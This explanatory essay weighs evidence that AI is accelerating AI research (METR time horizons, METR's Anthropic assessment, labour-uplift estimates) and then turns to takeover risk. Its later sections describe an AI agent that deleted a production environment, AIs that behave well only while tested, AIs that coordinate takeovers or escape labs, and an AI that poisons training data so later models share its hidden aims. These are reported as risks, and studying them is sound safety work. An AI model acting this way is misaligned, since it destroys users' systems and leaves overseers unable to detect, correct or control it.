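Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. The third term gives the resulting increase in the AI's capability. The second gives the extra research effort that the more capable AI contributes, and the first gives the further gains in efficiency from that effort. Progress accelerates if the original 1% eventually produces more than another 1%, but if it produces less, each round adds less than the one before.

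The return to research is r in the growth equation. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year.

The third term uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. The score has no natural unit, so capability is defined as an exponential function of it. On that definition, 1% more efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the score.

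The second term is the least certain. If the other two are 1 and 6.5, it must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the loop to sustain itself. That means each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

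Cunningham and colleagues think four times is very likely an overestimate. METR surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same range. At that rate, the loop would have to be 3.5 to 7 times as strong to sustain itself.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect is growing. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9%, but each of those four would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

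The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort is growing as assumed, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research could be below 1 and the threshold above 15%.

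AI companies have much of the data that could narrow this down. Outsiders don't know how much compute recent models took to train, or how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share spent on AI labour. They would like companies to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would show directly whether one can replace the other. A much cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

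In a note METR (2026) published in July, two of the paper's authors called the calibration a very loose first draft. They listed several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Faster AI research without broader ability

Even a loop that passes this test might not improve everything AI does. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow capability to feed back into AI research. An AI could therefore get much better at optimising code while improving slowly as a lawyer or a nurse.

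This is plausible because developers can most easily train AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to such training, and argues that this training doesn't necessarily give models the other abilities that research needs. Scores on research benchmarks could then rise faster than models' ability to do research, because benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to score.

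The acceleration might also be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step 100 times as efficient would almost double overall efficiency, and eliminating its compute use entirely would only double it. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. They can also end because a method is already near its limit. If code already uses a chip's full power half the time, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

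Narrow progress could still become broad. An AI built to score well on research benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field. Some narrow abilities are also dangerous without becoming broad. Chan and colleagues name hacking as an area where AI could become superhuman long before it becomes generally superhuman. They think this order would give society more time to respond to generally superhuman AI, but society would have to deal with superhuman hacking first.

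### The dispute over diminishing returns

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam makes one of the most detailed arguments against an imminent explosion. Naam uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues but concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong. Judging by the survey figures above, much of this gap could come from disagreement about how much AI helps researchers today.

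Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the rest of the case. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money. Finally, Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but this point looks weaker now because METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic in November.

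Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Both can be true because companies have increased their spending so quickly, but progress that depends on ever-larger budgets is not self-sustaining.

One complaint about such evidence is that the result depends on the choice of axes. On the Epoch index, every 15 points takes about ten times as much effective compute as the previous 15, so a chart of the score against compute shows sharply diminishing returns. If the chart instead uses capability as Cunningham and colleagues define it, the same data show sharply increasing returns, since 1% more compute gives 6.5% more capability. Neither chart shows how much 15 points improves the AI's usefulness as a researcher.

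The complaint is right about the charts but doesn't invalidate the three-part test. Stretching the capability scale makes capability respond more strongly to efficiency and research effort respond less strongly to capability by the same factor, so the two changes cancel out. Naam's strongest argument is therefore the estimate of the loop's strength, which doesn't depend on how anyone draws the curve.

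Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks AI will improve at AI research the way it improved at mathematics. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel attributes this progress to computers being able to check the answers, which lets an AI practise thousands of times, and believes AI research has the same advantage.

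One reader objected that people who use AI at work every day don't see anything like this. Patel agrees that current systems are worse than humans at almost everything, but replies that they can speed up AI research without being good at most jobs. GPT-6 is still too narrow to replace a video editor, yet it is better than GPT-3 at almost everything. Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

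Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part is deciding what to measure. Researchers have to turn a vague aim into a score that an AI can't raise by cheating, and mistakes take a lot of work to fix later. Patel answered that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Improvements in learning methods also tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

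This is a convincing answer to the claim that nobody can measure general progress. It's less convincing as a reason to expect fast progress, because a test with a clear answer can still take a lot of compute. Checking a mathematical proof takes little, but finding out whether a new learning method could rediscover relativity means training a model, perhaps a large one, from scratch on old books, then repeating this for the next idea. Patel's comparison with mathematics therefore works only if small experiments can predict what large models will do, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data.

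### Which frictions set a limit

Some frictions put a ceiling on the pace of progress that no amount of AI labour can raise. Others only postpone the acceleration, and several could do either:

| Friction | Sets a ceiling if | Only causes delay if |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs | AI keeps getting better at learning from small experiments |
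| Data | learning depends on slow feedback from the physical world | AI can generate and check its own data |
| Tasks AI can't do | the remaining share stops shrinking | AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks |
| Long training runs | gains per run stay about the same size | gains per run keep growing, or quick updates replace most long runs |
| Crowded research | more capable AI adds little beyond what extra copies would | faster and more capable AI keeps finding new ideas |

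Compute is the constraint most likely to cap the speed of research at a low level. If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute (σ) is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equally important, unlimited AI labour with fixed compute only doubles research effort, which is far too little for an intelligence explosion. A limit on the tasks AI can do might not hold research back until it was already many times faster than today.

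A limit on compute would not be permanent, because the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. But more chips allow more full-scale experiments only if companies don't use them all to make training runs bigger. The pace would also depend on how quickly companies could build data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects.

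## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

AI has sped up AI research so far despite these frictions. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. Much of the evidence is secret, but public measurements also show what AI can do and how companies use it.

### How METR measures time horizons

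METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates time horizons, the lengths of task that AI models complete half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each AI model six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

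P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon. The constant k sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. If k is 1, a model with a four-hour time horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works on them. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can replace two hours of an employee's work. The people METR hires are new to each project, so they take longer than someone who already knows the code. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which most jobs don't.

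METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. Growth seems to have sped up in 2024, and *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The estimate depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the average doubling time since the start of 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the average over the whole period hardly changed, at about 196 days.

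Time horizons have exceeded most predictions. In January 2026, the longest that METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the prediction already looked much too low. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

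### Why very long tasks are hard to measure

The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. For the longest tasks, METR also had to guess more often how long a person would take. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

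METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. The rest of its title is a warning that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Few people can spend weeks on a test task, so estimates of how long very long tasks take humans will probably remain partly guesswork.

These errors affect the trend much less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects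 only the long tasks would be worse. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the doubling time.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the fast growth in earlier years may have come from models passing through this easier range. That can't explain the recent growth, which is all at longer horizons.

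The November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports both results. Designing tests is a large part of AI research, so a model with a week-long horizon can still be poor at some of the work that matters most for the feedback loop.

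### What AI does inside the companies

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and research systems, according to Tom's Hardware. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code as in earlier years. Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up from 26% six months before. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. The best model made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026.

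Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. AI can write long-winded code, and some of it goes into projects that nobody would have bothered with before. The 52-fold speed-up is more impressive, but it comes from a task that suits AI, with a single number to improve and a quick way to check it.

OpenAI published more detailed figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It sorted the tasks that researchers gave to AI agents by how long a person would need, then estimated how often the agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the results, which are in the first two rows below. The other two rows are a rough calculation that fits METR's curve to them:

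| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length of task with 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied length of task with 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The agents' success rate also varied a lot by type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for watching training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

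A horizon of 2.2 hours is far below the work week that METR's tasks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. For the same models, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam concludes that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing.

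Naam is right about the gap. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In a study included in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

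But the claim of slow growth depends on using an 80% success threshold. In the rough calculation above, the 80% horizon hardly changed in seven months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its original one. The 80% numbers are also less reliable, because they are extrapolated from success rates well below 50%. OpenAI adds that its researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. If they gave the agents harder problems as the models improved, the true growth was faster than measured.

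An agent that succeeds at 50% of its tasks can be very useful in research if a researcher can quickly tell which attempts failed. It saves much less work if checking a result takes as long as doing the task.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough outside study so far of how fast an AI company is progressing. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

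The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. It allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how difficult the test questions are. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

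METR also repeated the analysis with models from all developers and got 1.4. It offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's scores from the earlier period may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a worse guide to real ability.

Most of the METR team settled on a speedup of about two times for well-specified tasks, partly because of evidence that isn't public, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. News reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds broader than what METR measured.

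METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. So far AI mostly helps people do research. It can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

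Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, and that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

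The redactions make it harder for outsiders to assess the cause of the acceleration than its size. Outsiders can argue about the published scores, but they can't examine the reasons for the 80% figure, which bears most directly on whether the feedback loop has started.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public about these risks. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research but did not think the speed had doubled yet, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic was less confident than before because its best tests had become too easy for its models. The private version of the report expressed even less confidence, and METR calculated from it that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

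METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The uncertainty is so wide that 1.97 is effectively the same as two, so Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its evidence justified.

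### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers work about ten times faster with AI than without it, a ratio called labour uplift. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, so the estimate relies on public information.

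First, better algorithms are only one source of growth in effective compute. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency and training compute each used to double once a year, so effective compute doubled twice a year. To grow twice as fast, effective compute would have to double four times a year. If training compute still doubled only once, algorithmic efficiency would have to double three times, which is three times its old pace. If algorithms had originally provided two of three yearly doublings, they would now have to provide five of six, which is 2.5 times their old pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

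Second, better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and combine like this:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise fourfold to double the pace of progress and ninefold to triple it.

Third, ideas get harder to find. After a year of algorithmic progress at twice the old pace, researchers have used up two years' worth of ideas, but their numbers have grown by only one year's worth of hiring. AI has to make up the difference, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate from a range of four to nine to about ten, but considers a much higher or lower number plausible.

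Cotra compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. They would think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast, but their experiments would still run at normal speed. This is different from having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way.

The first two steps are easy to repeat with METR's other estimates. This table assumes that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, and that AI labour caused the whole acceleration:

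| Overall progress compared with before | Algorithmic progress compared with before | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | about 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | about 3 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | about 8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | about 23 times |

The range METR considers possible therefore runs from a modest gain to one larger than anyone at Anthropic reports. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration in the third row, the uplift falls from about eight to about six.

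The equal weighting of labour and compute matters just as much. If labour had two-thirds of the weight, the uplift in the third row would be about five. If it had one-third, which is closer to its share of OpenAI's research budget, the uplift would be about 22. A result that high suggests at least one of the assumptions is wrong. For example, Anthropic may have had more compute for experiments than the old trend implies. Twice as much compute would halve the labour uplift needed in the third row, from about eight to about four.

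The derivation also bears on the dispute over compute bottlenecks. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 0.5, unlimited AI labour could at most double research effort, and it would be hard to explain how labour alone made algorithmic progress 2.8 times as fast. So if METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, the most pessimistic estimates of σ are probably too low, at least for the kind of research Anthropic is doing now.

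### Do researchers know how much faster they are?

Anthropic's staff say their best internal model makes them about 12 times as fast, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate of ten. But the number comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Agreement between two such rough numbers is weak evidence, particularly when they may not measure the same thing. Cotra's measure of uplift covers all of a researcher's work, including the parts AI barely helps with, while people answering a quick poll may think mainly of tasks such as coding.

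People also use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped. One researcher told METR that staff used to give up on some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now try many more. Someone who runs ten experiments a week instead of one may feel ten times as productive, but the gain is smaller if they used to skip the other nine because those weren't very promising.

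METR (2026) found a similar gap in its survey of technical workers, who thought AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Other evidence from the spring and summer also points to a smaller uplift than 12. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic assumptions to estimate the uplift from eight times as much code, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The uplift was above two in every economic model, and about 2.8 under the square-root formula. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. In April, after Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that staff were very unlikely to be getting as much done as if they were four times as fast at everything. Newer AI models have come out since, so none of this rules out a larger uplift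 by October.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is far short of ten times. The question was hypothetical, though, and researchers may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of having no AI. OpenAI may also gain less from AI than Anthropic does.

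People can be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is little evidence about today's tools, but the misjudgement is still a reason for caution about self-reported estimates. The technical workers in the 2026 survey estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial that found a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right.

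METR (2026) applied the same caution when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It gave little weight to a staff survey because of its small sample, its wording and METR's earlier findings about how badly people answer such questions. The Slack polls are no more rigorous than that survey, although they support an alarming conclusion rather than a reassuring one.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

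Anthropic's models may have improved in a single jump rather than at a lastingly faster pace. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, belongs to a family of larger models and scored far above its predecessors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after it. The unreleased models that METR saw make this explanation less likely and raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

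A jump at Mythos could explain part of the rise in METR's chart. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that such a jump, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. By the first two steps of Cotra's calculation, growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate would still require a labour uplift of about five.

A burst of spending could also speed up AI progress for a while without any feedback from AI. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that money buys chips. METR's finding about training compute is good evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic also had unusually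 large amounts of compute for experiments, or how much hiring contributed. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Progress on tests may also have sped up because companies found a better way to train for them. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and traced it to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks like those in the tests, which may inflate scores even if nobody tunes a model to a particular test. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

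Counting discoveries is one way around the problems with tests. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Real discoveries are harder to fake than test scores, but only the records on algorithms are directly relevant to AI research. A surge of new theorems would show that AI had become useful to mathematicians, but it wouldn't necessarily make the next model arrive sooner. Public records also leave out the algorithms that AI companies keep secret, so an acceleration inside Anthropic might not show up in them at all.

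## How a mistake could become permanent

In December 2025, an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote the software environment behind AWS Cost Explorer, a tool in Amazon's cloud service. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), this caused an outage of more than 13 hours. Engineers could still undo the mistake.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts even a civilisation-wide catastrophe as recoverable if people survive, can rebuild, and can still influence their future. Three outcomes don't meet these conditions: extinction, a collapse that civilisation never recovers from, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but never regain a say in where the world is heading. Anyone arguing that an AI mistake could be permanent therefore has to show that AI could do great harm, and also explain why nobody could intervene during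 the disaster or repair the damage afterwards.

### The first critical try

The best-known argument of this kind is short:

1. At some point, an AI system will be able to take control of the world if it tries.
2. If that system is misaligned and does try, people will lose the ability to correct it or start again.
3. So alignment has to work the first time such a system exists.

In a June 2022 list of AI dangers, Yudkowsky argued that people could solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, and that most of the danger comes from not having them. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* quotes this passage.

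The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't establish how likely failure is. That depends on a further premise, that people won't learn enough from weaker systems. Yudkowsky (2026) defends this premise in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He argues that researchers can only learn from experiments that people survive, so they have to test AI that can't take over. An AI that can take over is in a different situation and may know that, so the earlier tests don't show whether people can trust it, just as lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion.

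People often confuse the claim that "you have to get it right on the first critical try" with the claim that "you can't learn anything beforehand". In a passage quoted in the replies to Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky shifts from the first claim to the second. In the essay, Yudkowsky accepts that earlier experiments teach something but denies that they will teach enough. The researcher Sam Marks replied that work on weaker AI could substantially change the odds, and that Yudkowsky rarely engages with the best reasons for thinking so.

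They disagree about how much lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones, and the essay has no measurements of this. Some researchers have become much more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

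### The comparison with space probes

Yudkowsky supports the argument with failures from spaceflight and war. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had made it able to receive software updates from Earth in case problems needed fixing. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact.

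In 1993, NASA lost Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked into the feed lines during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics very well and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on the ground could reproduce 11 months of weightlessness.

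Both cases have parallels in AI. A developer's means of correcting an AI, such as retraining it or shutting it down, can fail, as Viking's antenna did. Tests of a contained AI may also miss problems that appear only when it has real power.

AI looks harder than spaceflight in two respects. Engineers understand rockets far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model, and an AI, unlike a rocket, can try to work out whether it is being tested. In a reply to the essay, Kokotajlo calls this a huge difference from almost every other field of engineering. An AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

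In other respects, AI looks easier. A probe is out of reach once it launches, while developers can inspect, retrain or switch off an AI as long as it is too weak to prevent them. They can also repeat their experiments. A former aerospace engineer said in another reply that about half of the small satellites known as CubeSats launched up to 2009 were dead on arrival or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, mostly because companies launched many copies of the same design or used parts that had already flown. Repetition helps a lot when each attempt closely resembles the last, but a much more capable AI might not closely resemble the ones developers had already tested.

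Yudkowsky's other example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built against a German invasion. German troops came through the Ardennes forest instead, and France fell before it could use what it had learned. But one reader noted that Germany had only one chance too, and its plan worked. A misaligned AI might also get only one attempt at a takeover, because a failed attempt would expose it. Having a single try makes mistakes more serious for both sides, but it doesn't show which side is more likely to make one.

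Another reader asked whether every threat of extinction is "one-shot" in this sense. An asteroid on course for Earth would kill everyone, but with enough warning, people could send a second mission if the first failed, as long as they did so before the asteroid hit. Building a superintelligence is different because the attempt could create something that prevents any further attempts.

There may also be several critical tries. Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion to involve a series of AI generations, each of which builds the next and could go wrong in its own way. If each try independently had a one-third chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 56% after two tries and 70% after three. But the tries probably wouldn't be independent. A method that worked on one generation would be more likely to work on the next, which would make the total risk lower.

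Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies race through an intelligence explosion with their current plans, but he thinks companies could make some attempts less dangerous. Very realistic tests would make the real event less of a first attempt. Monitoring, backup defences and rewards for cooperative AI systems would make a failure less likely to be fatal.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

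The first premise of the argument, that some AI will be able to take over, may not come true. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith separates four ways in which AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage:

| Type | What would have to happen for people to lose control | How people might prevent the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
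| Coordination | A group of AIs agrees to take over together | Stop AIs from coordinating, and rely less on AIs to guard other AIs |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power at around the same time, without a joint plan | Very hard, because blocking communication isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a longer period, without a joint plan | Catch and correct each case before the next one |

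Carlsmith wants people to keep power widely distributed and keep improving defences, so that no single AI can take over. An intelligence explosion would make that harder, because one AI could get far ahead of everything that might oppose it.

People may need AIs to oppose other AIs. For example, it might take a superhuman AI to defend a network against a superhuman AI hacker. If AIs do most of the guarding, the guards and the systems they guard against could take over together. People could reduce this dependence by leaving some of the guarding to software that doesn't pursue goals of its own, or to defences they can verify themselves. AIs that could take over together might also have no secret way to communicate. Even so, Carlsmith expects that some group of AIs will eventually be able to coordinate a takeover if development continues unabated.

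AIs could also act at the same time without agreeing to. A war or natural disaster might make seizing power look more promising to many of them at once, or one AI's visible attempt might prompt others to join in. If a second AI escapes from a laboratory six months after the first, people may already have dealt with the first, but if the escapes are days apart, they have to deal with both at once.

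This analysis makes a single decisive moment seem less likely. An AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover would probably rise gradually from one system to the next, so there might be no clear first system capable of it. People might also get through the dangerous period without having solved alignment, if ordinary training turned out not to produce AIs that fake good behaviour. But relying on that would be extremely risky, because nobody would know beforehand whether it was true.

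Carlsmith's four types all involve AIs seeking power. One reader objected that people could lose meaningful control before any AI had a decisive advantage, because they couldn't or wouldn't stop a process that was going badly. At least five routes lead to a permanent loss, and some don't require a power-seeking AI.

### Loss of human oversight

Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over more of the research from people, they could lose both the opportunities to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. AI systems could supervise other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes "slow capture", a similar process across whole sectors in which organisations come to depend on AI over several years while their staff lose skills and their oversight weakens.

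Early on, a company can easily reverse its reliance on automated research by pausing it while staff study what the AI systems have been doing. This becomes harder once the people who understood the work have left, because their replacements may have to learn it from the same systems they are supposed to check.

Loss of oversight is dangerous because other errors could go unnoticed until they are much harder to correct. It might do no harm by itself, since people may never need the skills they have lost if the AI systems are well aligned and competent.

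### Flawed systems that shape their successors

Chan and colleagues write that a misaligned AI could "poison" the development of later systems. For instance, an AI that prepares training data could add examples that teach the next model to share its hidden aims. The next model could do the same, and the flaw would outlast the system that introduced it.

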